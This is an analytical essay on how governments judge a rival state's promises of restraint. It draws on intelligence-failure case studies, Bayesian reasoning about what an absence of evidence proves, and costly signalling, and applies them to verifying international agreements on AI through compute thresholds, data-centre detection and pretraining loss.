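Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, gave the example of South Africa in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site there. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could not think of an enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. South Africa later built six nuclear bombs. Heuer warned analysts that when a foreign government's behaviour seemed irrational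 to them, they had probably failed to see the situation as its leaders did.

Analysts can also wrongly assume that a rival knows what they know. After the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA's director asked outside consultants to find out what had gone wrong. Their *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process* (1963) defended the analysts' view that Soviet leaders were cautious. The consultants thought Soviet leaders had misread the American mood and so considered the gamble of putting missiles in Cuba much safer than it was. The analysts had gone wrong by assuming that Soviet leaders had roughly the same information as they did.

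The consultants also thought the analysts had underestimated how much the Soviet Union would gain from putting missiles in Cuba. Until early September 1962 the agencies kept saying that missiles there would add little to Soviet strength, because missiles on Soviet soil could already reach the same American targets. Yet the agencies had concluded months earlier that the Soviet Union had only a few of those long-range missiles.

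If the consultants were right, mirror-imaging is hard to correct, because an analyst can study a leader's values for years and still not know what his advisers recently told him.

The same habit can cause false alarms. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure, pointed out that analysts could not see why Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. One likely reason is that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

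An American might wrongly assume that no Chinese general would let military AI make an important decision because no American general would. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who believe that may be more willing than Americans to rely on machines, or less willing because the Communist Party also insists on controlling the army. An analyst would have to find out which, rather than rely on his own feelings about machines.

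### What leaders trust and what analysts count

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn what people use as evidence of a rival's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares political leaders with intelligence services in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration facing Mikhail Gorbachev.

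She tested two common theories. In one, observers infer a rival's intentions from its military strength. In the other, they look at actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a war, and ignore talk, because a government that means harm can make a friendly promise as easily as one that doesn't. For each period, she checked whether people changed their minds when each theory predicted they would, and what reasons they gave in minutes, letters and memos.

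Neither theory fitted leaders well. They paid some attention to costly actions but disagreed about what those actions meant. They gave great weight to meetings and to events that affected them personally. After first meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed like someone who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany occupied most of what was left of Czechoslovakia, breaking a promise Hitler had made to him in person.

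Carter reacted in much the same way when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Six months earlier he had come home from a summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, feeling that the two understood each other. He said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had suspected a Soviet grand design since early 1978.

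Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to get permission to leave the Soviet Union. His first defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind about them, even after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

The intelligence services mostly judged intentions by counting weapons. American agencies in the late 1970s predicted that Soviet policy would become more aggressive as Soviet forces grew, and the agencies that thought those forces strongest also expected the most aggression. Their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. British military chiefs calculated in April 1938 that Germany would not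 be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged the rival correctly, but in hindsight Chamberlain was badly wrong and Reagan was largely right. Reagan also revised his view about a year before the American agencies revised theirs. One difference is that Reagan's impression agreed with Soviet actions, since by 1988 Gorbachev had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan and reforming the Soviet political system. Chamberlain trusted his impression over what Germany had already done.

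The evidence covers only three periods, and in each a Western democracy was judging a dictatorship. In Britain, the Foreign Office was mainly responsible for judging political intentions, so it is not very surprising that the military chiefs counted army divisions. But the contrast between leaders and analysts is very clear in the two American cases.

Leaders who meet a rival in person notice tone of voice, mannerisms and mood, and come away surer of their judgment. Nobody else can check those impressions, and even the leader's own experts may defer to them. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled that when the president disagreed with the agency about Brezhnev, Turner had to concede that "maybe he understood Brezhnev better than we". So a leader's confidence after a summit adds little to the promise itself. When an official describes a private conversation, as Scott Bessent did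 after Shenzhen, listeners would do better to ask whether anything the rival has done since would have led them to the same conclusion without the meeting.

### Judgments that expire

Even a leader who reads his counterpart perfectly learns only what the counterpart intends at the time. In 1936 the United States and other naval powers agreed that their submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. The Americans probably meant it, since they had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely over such sinkings. But within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. A Japanese analyst in 1936 could have judged American intentions correctly and still been wrong to predict that the Americans would hold back in a war.

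A new leader, a new threat or a change in technology can have the same effect. A government may agree to keep a person in control of every drone strike while its drones can communicate with their operators, then reconsider once an enemy starts jamming the radio link.

Analysts often notice such changes late. The consultants who studied the Cuba failure observed that analysts can fit many new facts into an established picture of a rival before anyone questions it. They wanted the agencies to mark any passage copied or paraphrased from an earlier estimate, so that someone would reconsider it. They also found that readers missed changes in the agencies' judgments. In September 1962 the agencies reversed their view that missiles in Cuba would do Moscow little good, and one of the consultants overlooked the reversal even though he was reading the estimates in order.

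A belief that a rival is hostile can also persist after the facts change. Yarhi-Milo notes that five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, American agencies were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

### What a rival hides, and what its leaders do not know

A government can also be wrong about a rival that has not changed its mind. Analysts may understand a rival's leaders well and still miss a programme those leaders have hidden, as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons inside an organisation that officially made medicines. Understanding the leaders better would not have corrected that error, because the analysts lacked the facts.

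Sometimes a rival's leaders don't know what their own military is doing. In January 2011 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing when the Chinese military made the first test flight of a new stealth fighter. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about it, and afterwards told reporters that the civilian leaders had seemed surprised. They may have been acting. But if their surprise was real, Hu could have sincerely assured Gates the day before that no such test was coming, and been wrong.

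Jervis argued in the 1970s that governments regularly see more planning and central control in a rival's behaviour than there is. Someone who makes that mistake will treat a rival president's promise as if it bound every ministry, regiment and laboratory in the country.

Companies make the problem worse because they can act without their government's knowledge. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers, after misdescribing it to Japanese export officials. Japan, an American ally, had no wish to help the Soviet navy. Private companies build most of the leading AI models in both the United States and China, so either president could make an honest promise about military AI without knowing what a contractor had put into a drone's software.

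### Who gains from the answer

Officials may want a particular answer before they have seen any evidence. A minister just back from a summit wants to show that it achieved something, and an air force that wants a new bomber can argue for it more easily if the rival is building one. An official who opposes regulating AI can use either answer. If the rival won't hold back, he can say that rules at home would mean losing the race. If the rival has already agreed to hold back, he can say that nobody needs a treaty.

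In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner studied when leaders politicise intelligence, by which he means pressing agencies to support their policies. He argued that they are most likely to do so when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over critics at home. Intelligence helps them do this because it sounds authoritative and the critics cannot see the evidence behind it.

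Analysts may come under pressure to give reassuring judgments. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson's administration was telling Americans that the war in Vietnam was going well. CIA analysts wanted to put enemy strength at close to 500,000, counting part-time militia, but the American command in Saigon would not accept a total above about 300,000. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, eventually agreed to an estimate that gave no figure for the militia.

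Two years later Helms came under pressure in the opposite direction. Richard Nixon's administration was defending a planned anti-missile system, and his defence secretary had said publicly that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. The agencies had drafted a paragraph saying it was highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would seek that ability in the coming years. When the defence secretary's office complained that this contradicted his public position, Helms removed the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissenting footnote.

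In 1969, officials suppressed a judgment of restraint because it was inconvenient. Cases this clear are rare, because analysts usually know what their readers hope to hear without being given an order, and an analyst who agrees with the president may sincerely share his view. Rovner concluded that politicisation had contributed to the errors about Iraq's weapons, but the official commission did not.

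Outsiders who can't see the drafts can still ask what the speaker stands to gain. Reagan's officials needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan when they certified that Pakistan had no bomb, so their claim deserved less trust than the same claim from someone who wanted to cut off aid to Pakistan. An assurance that China will hold back on AI likewise deserves more trust if it comes from a general who is asking for money to counter Chinese AI.

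### Are such failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the American political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms weaken once the memory of the last disaster fades. He blamed most major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He thought the usual remedies either demanded too much of leaders' time or created new problems while solving old ones.

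Always assuming the worst can make later warnings less persuasive. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the false alarm of spring 1973 more seriously than his intelligence officers did, and complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against them. In October they were wrong. Betts also repeats a story about a Foreign Office researcher who boasted that he "was only wrong twice" in denying every prediction of war that colleagues brought him between 1903 and 1950.

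Even if some failures are inevitable, agencies might have fewer of them. The 1963 consultants hoped only to raise the agencies' batting average "by a few per cent". According to *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024), people keep trying because investigators find that accurate signals had reached the agencies before every major failure, so it always looks as if a better method would have caught them.

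One popular remedy is to make sure somebody disagrees. The consultants rejected appointing a professional devil's advocate because nobody can be sceptical all the time and colleagues would not take a man seriously if he was paid to object. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, was disappointed by their report and thought the consultants were too close to the people they were judging. He wanted a couple of real sceptics among the estimators.

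Israel created a devil's advocate unit after the 1973 war, and it still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised the country again. The unit may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many smaller errors it prevented. A more basic limit is that channels for dissent help only when someone disagrees. The State Department's footnote in 1969 let readers see a disagreement, but on Cuba almost everyone in the agencies shared the same wrong judgment.

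### Testing the remedies

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation with the fewest. Heuer wanted to stop people from collecting support for a favourite explanation when the same evidence would fit the others just as well.

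The rule can lead an analyst to choose an explanation that no evidence supports. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support the idea that China is holding back and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. A competing explanation has no support and one mild contradiction, for a score of −1, so an analyst who follows the rule will choose it.

After the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques. Agencies in several countries trained analysts in one of these, the analysis of competing hypotheses, with hardly any evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported one of the few proper tests in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts, most fairly new to the job, either to half a day's training in the technique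 or to a group that used whatever method it liked.

Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke. They also knew what share of each tribe each fact applied to. The correct answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46% if the facts were independent.

| | Trained in the technique | Not trained |
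|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

*Source: Dhami and colleagues. Totals vary because some answers could not be scored.*

Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. With so few analysts, the 3-point difference in accuracy is compatible with the technique doing anything from a lot of good to considerable harm. The evidence for the difference in the second row is much stronger. The technique has no step for considering base rates, which here were the sizes of the tribes, and the trained analysts mostly ignored them. That would be a serious omission in forecasts of restraint, because the rate at which countries have held back in the past is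 one of the few solid figures available.

Analysts trained in the technique were much better at telling which facts were informative, but their answers were no more accurate. Only 5 of the 25 followed its central rule, which is to rely on the negative ratings alone. Dhami and colleagues therefore tested the technique as analysts use it, which may be worse than the way Heuer intended. Real cases are much messier, with missing reports and sources who lie, and the researchers saw no reason why the technique should do better there, though they did not test this. The six experiments on the technique so far suggest that it has little or no overall benefit.

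Writing down numbers looks more promising, because researchers can correct numerical estimates afterwards, which they could not do with "probably" and "possibly". The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained one. When researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. When they then averaged the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts, the error was 61% lower than the original. Some of this improvement is arithmetic, since random numbers also become more accurate when treated this way. But the averaged figures also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen with random numbers.

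Numbers may also help the people who read estimates. The consultants complained in 1963 that too many readers took "probably not" to mean "never", and suggested wording such as "at least a twenty per cent chance". In survey experiments that Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2017, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who read verbal ones. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. A government that asks its analysts for numbers therefore also needs to track how accurate each analyst's estimates are, so that it knows whose to trust.

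## How much does finding no evidence of a programme prove?

Many assurances amount to a statement that nobody has seen any sign of a programme. In 1965, for example, Robert McNamara said that nothing indicated the Soviet Union wanted a missile force as large as America's. Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan, but how strong it is depends on how likely observers would have been to see the thing if it had been there. Someone who looks around a bedroom and sees no bicycle can be fairly sure that there isn't one, but if they were looking for an earring, they have learned very little.

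### Putting numbers on it

Three numbers are enough to work out how much an unsuccessful search proves. The first, p, is the probability analysts assign, before they look, to the rival holding back. The detection probability, d, is the chance that they would notice a forbidden programme if one existed. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that they would think they had found one if none existed.

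Suppose analysts start out 60% confident that a rival is holding back (p = 0.6), and assume for now that there are no false alarms. Of 1,000 rivals in the same position, 600 would be holding back and 400 would be cheating. If the analysts have a 20% chance of detecting each cheat (d = 0.2), they catch 80 and miss 320. They find nothing in 920 cases, and the rival is holding back in 600 of those, or about 65%, so finding nothing raises their confidence by only about five points. If d is 0.9, they miss only 40 cheats, and their confidence rises to 600 out of 640, or about 94%.

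False alarms make some of the honest rivals look guilty, so fewer of them remain among those that look clean. With that included, the belief in restraint after finding nothing is:

p(1−f) / [p(1−f) + (1−p)(1−d)]

The numerator counts rivals that are holding back and show no evidence of a programme. The denominator adds those that are cheating but also show none. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief based on evidence.

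Suppose analysts have a 10% chance of raising the alarm over an honest rival (f = 0.1) and a 20% chance of raising it over a cheat (d = 0.2). Finding nothing then raises belief that the rival is honest from 60% to only 63%. If f equals d, finding nothing doesn't change that belief at all. An agency that had treated every informant's report of missiles in Cuba as a sign that missiles were there would have been in roughly that position, since the many reports from before 1962 were all wrong.

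Even with no false alarms, the analysts need a d of about 0.92 to raise their belief in restraint from 60% to 95%. Few single searches are that good, but the analysts can search more than once. If each search has a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance of missing it is 0.7 after one search, 0.49 after two and 0.082 after seven. Seven searches give a d of almost 0.918, which is slightly too low. An eighth raises d to 0.94 and belief in restraint to 96%.

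This calculation assumes that the looks are independent, so that missing the programme once does not make missing it again more likely. In practice they seldom are, because whatever hid the programme the first time usually hides it again. For example, if the programme is in a factory's basement, eight satellite photographs of the roof are little more likely to reveal it than one.

The difference can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that a cheating rival has put its programme underground, where no satellite can see it, and a 60% chance that each photograph will catch it otherwise. Each photograph still has a 30% chance overall of catching a cheating rival. But after eight photographs d, the chance that at least one has caught it, is just under 50%, and belief in restraint is 75%, rather than the 96% it would be if the photographs were independent. A thousand more photographs would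 not help, but an informant who had worked at the underground site might. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, also notes that combining independent methods makes a hidden data centre easier to find.

### What a promise adds

The same arithmetic works for promises. Suppose that 90% of rivals that are holding back would promise to do so, and that 70% of the others would make the same promise, hoping that everyone else would relax. If 600 out of 1,000 rivals are holding back, 540 of them make the promise, and so do 280 of the other 400. Hearing the promise therefore raises the probability of restraint from 60% to about 66%. A search with a one-in-five chance of detecting a programme would raise it almost as much if it found nothing.

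A refusal to promise would be more informative. Only 60 of the restrained rivals would refuse, compared with 120 of the others, so belief that a rival is restrained would fall to 33%, which gives a cheat a good reason to promise.

Economists and political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to show why such statements can be worthless. One state chooses how much of something in dispute to seize, and a second state must then fight or give way. The first state does not know how much a war would harm the second. Suppose the second state can announce beforehand what it would fight for. If a tough announcement made the first state take less, the second would make one however little it wanted to fight. Knowing this, the first state ignores the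 announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if the second had said nothing.

Honest governments suffer from this too. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

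Fearon was writing about threats, where a weak state wants to look tough. A state that is secretly building a weapon wants to look harmless, but its listeners still can't tell from its statements whether it is honest, because an honest state would say the same thing. Fearon did accept that statements can be somewhat credible between governments that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.

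#### Acts that a cheat would find expensive

A signal is informative when a lying state would not want to send it. Fearon listed five common ways to send such signals when making threats: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making it politically damaging at home for a leader to back down. He later sorted such signals into two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs, which means accepting a loss at once, as when they mobilise an army, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if they break their word.

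When a state demonstrates restraint, the total sacrifice matters less than how much more a cheat would lose than an honest state. A lavish signing ceremony costs both the same. A state that still wants a factory gives up far more by dismantling it in front of inspectors than a state that no longer wants it. A cheat would also lose heavily by letting inspectors choose at short notice which buildings to enter, or by protecting employees who report violations.

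For AI, one option that Koopmanschap and Barten describe is to gather a country's AI chips into buildings where inspectors have continuous access. A more drastic idea comes from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running, so a government that cheated would risk the rival shutting down its programme. But the rival would first have to notice the violation, and Forethought lists quick and reliable detection as the first challenge for this scheme.

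Suppose that half of restrained states would accept intrusive inspections, compared with 5% of cheats. Acceptance would then raise the probability that a state is restrained from 60% to 94%, as much as finding nothing in a search that had a 90% chance of detecting a programme. Refusal would lower it only to 44%, because honest states also have military secrets to protect. Fearon points out that a state may conceal its capabilities because revealing them would make it vulnerable.

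Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Joining a treaty is not always a costly signal. The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor one because it had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it with almost no effect on its germ programme. Bashar al-Assad gave up much more when he surrendered his declared chemicals, but he was able to do so because he kept something back.

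Politicians seem to notice costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how the politicians judged a state's resolve, and the public reacted to both too. The experiment did not test whether people are right to respond to such signals.

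### Where the starting belief comes from

We can't measure p, the probability before the search that the rival is holding back. The 60% used here is close to the share of Miller's nuclear judgments in which the country did hold back, but his sample may not tell us much about a powerful rival. Two reasonable officials could easily start from 30% and 85%. The table shows how likely each would think restraint is after a search that finds nothing, assuming no false alarms.

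| Belief before looking | After, if d = 0.2 | After, if d = 0.5 | After, if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 46% | 81% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 94% |
| 85% | 88% | 92% | 98% |

The two officials begin 55 points apart. After a weak search finds nothing, they are still 53 points apart, and each may think the evidence supports him. After a strong search finds nothing, the gap is 17 points. So if an official says he is confident because his agencies found nothing, but their search was weak, he had nearly all of that confidence before they looked.

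Analysts can also count the same lack of reports twice. If they put the probability that the rival is holding back at 60% partly because nobody has ever reported a programme, they cannot then raise it for the same reason.

### Estimating d for a programme nobody has seen

One way to estimate d is to look at how often similar monitoring has worked. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the systems for checking several American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties, or in the network that listens for nuclear tests. These systems had detected every known attempt at a serious violation, of which there were at most a few. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections did much worse, because they concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

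A perfect detection record over a few attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. A system that catches only half of all violations has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also omits violations that nobody discovered, so it tends to overstate the detection rate, d.

Scientists can work out what some sensors should detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur, in north-west China, on 22 June 2020. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion, and that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Five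 days later Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited the finding to rebut the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

The finding was strong evidence against a test well above 500 tonnes, for which d is close to 1, but the reports concerned tests in the hundreds of tonnes. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur and that it was almost certainly an explosion. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, thought the signal too weak to confirm or rule out a test. The CTBTO (2026) said the same day that it had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to judge their cause.

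American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a test, according to *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push for a completely new nuclear arsenal* (Cohen and Atwood, 2026). China denies it. The monitoring network cannot settle the dispute, because it could have missed a test that small.

Governments can also estimate d by staging the activity they want to detect. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, as the United States says China did. On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to get better at detecting such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). For other kinds of programme, a government could have one team hide a mock project and see whether analysts who had not been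 told about it could find it.

Estimates for AI are much rougher. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but a rival might try harder to hide a data centre than these owners did. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. This doesn't make d 0.985, because a secret project might need only the chips they missed. The group acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

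Philosophers disagree about how to treat this uncertainty. Elliott Sober took the slogan about absence of evidence to mean that absence is usually weak evidence. Strevens replied in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008) that absence is usually not objective evidence, because nobody has an objective figure for how likely a sign would have been. Both points matter to an intelligence agency. Analysts who think d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9 can use the average, 0.55, which raises their belief that there is no programme from 60% to 77%. But they should also tell readers that the answer could be 65% or 94%, depending on the true value of d, which they do not know.

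Even a good estimate of d goes out of date. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. Meanwhile, commercial demand steadily improves AI and manufacturing tools that could help a state build a bomb in secret. If they are right, past detection rates may overstate the chance of detecting the next programme.

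### When the rival knows where the sensors are

A rival that knows how others are watching it will build the kind of programme they are least likely to find. American satellites spotted India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995, but an estimate of d, the chance of detection, based on that success would have been far too high for 1998, because Indian engineers had learned from the episode how to hide their work.

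Rivals can also plant false signs. Decoys and rumours raise f, the chance of a false alarm. They also lower d, the chance of detecting a real programme, because analysts who have wasted months on false alarms will demand stronger evidence before they report anything. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, finding nothing raises belief that there is no programme from 60% to 75%, instead of to 94%, even though the analysts have as many satellites as before. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, so that human agents will matter more.

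Governments can also suspect too much deception. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because he thought they were waiting to strike together. The government later interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one.

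A rival can hide a programme so well that finding no evidence of it proves almost nothing. Finding nothing would suggest cheating only if an honest rival were more likely than a cheating one to produce apparent evidence of a programme. This could happen if the cheating state hid everything and the honest one didn't bother to, but anyone who believes this needs evidence beyond the failure to find a programme.

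### Saying how likely a sign would have been

An official who says "we see no sign" of a programme should therefore also say how likely they would be to see one if the programme existed. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, did this for hidden stores of nuclear weapons. They judged that a country relying on its own satellites and other sensors would probably have a low chance of finding a store, because the radiation can be detected only within about 100 metres and ordinary vans can move the weapons. The CTBTO did the same for nuclear tests by giving its 500-tonne detection threshold. Neither gave a percentage, but readers could tell what might exist despite the lack of evidence.

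A useful assurance about AI might read: "We have seen no sign that this country is building drones that choose their own targets. If it had started a large programme in the past two years, there is about a one in five chance that we would have noticed." Someone who had thought restraint 60% likely would know to raise that estimate only to 65%, and could decide whether that was enough given the consequences of being wrong. Someone who heard only the first sentence might raise it much further.

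Officials may object that such a figure would help the rival find gaps in their surveillance, but they could publish a broad range and give legislators the details in private. If they cannot give anyone even a rough range, they do not know how much their failure to find a programme proves, and nobody else should be reassured by it.

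## What evidence could show that a state is holding back on AI?

The chance of catching a state that breaks a promise about AI depends heavily on what it promised. An official might say that a rival is not trying to build AI far beyond human ability, that it does not let weapons choose and attack targets on their own, or that it keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A project to build superhuman AI would probably need large data centres, which satellites can photograph. But a few engineers could make a drone autonomous, or put an AI model into a nuclear warning centre, just by installing software.

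### AI far beyond human ability

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts a project as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Work on that scale leaves traces. Manufacturers know who bought the chips, utilities supply the power, and builders put up halls with heavy cooling equipment. Hundreds of people also know about the project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Both lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

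This evidence shows only that a country has a large AI programme, and the United States and China both openly have one. A data centre running a chatbot looks the same from above as one training a model to outdo every human scientist, and the same building may do both in one week. Outsiders can test only the models a country releases. Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models, so its gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

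The claim is also about an aim, which leaves no direct evidence. A company might even build superhuman AI unintentionally by continuing to improve an ordinary product. Any agreement would therefore have to limit something measurable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing used for training, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more precise rule.

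#### How much computing does a model take?

Suppose two governments promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold also used in a Californian AI law. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. About 30,000 of them would reach the limit in a little over three months and, with cooling, would draw around 40 megawatts. The satellite-image search program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would probably find a site that large.

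But outsiders struggle to estimate how much computing a company has used, even in an open society. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing used to train its Claude models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The same day Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

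The people who made those estimates could use Anthropic's models and read its technical reports, access that nobody watching a foreign military laboratory would have, and they still tended to guess too high. An inspector who trusted their estimates might have wrongly accused Anthropic of exceeding a 10²⁶ limit. The same error could help a state cheat, because if capable models need less computing than outsiders believe, a hidden project may be smaller than the one inspectors are looking for.

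According to IT之家, McCandlish also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. A training run of that size would use about 3,000 H100s for three months and draw around 4 megawatts, so the image-searching program would probably miss the site.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figures either, and the company might want investors to think it is efficient. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so Anthropic was probably not understating its computing to avoid rules.

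#### What companies know about themselves

AI companies have better measures of their own progress, but they usually keep them secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (in this case OpenAI's own code) before it learns to carry out tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's figure had fallen about seven times faster since February than between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders could not see this for about nine months, although OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

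OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as happened with four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
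| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The score is an index that Anthropic uses internally. Source: IT之家.*

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors based at the companies.

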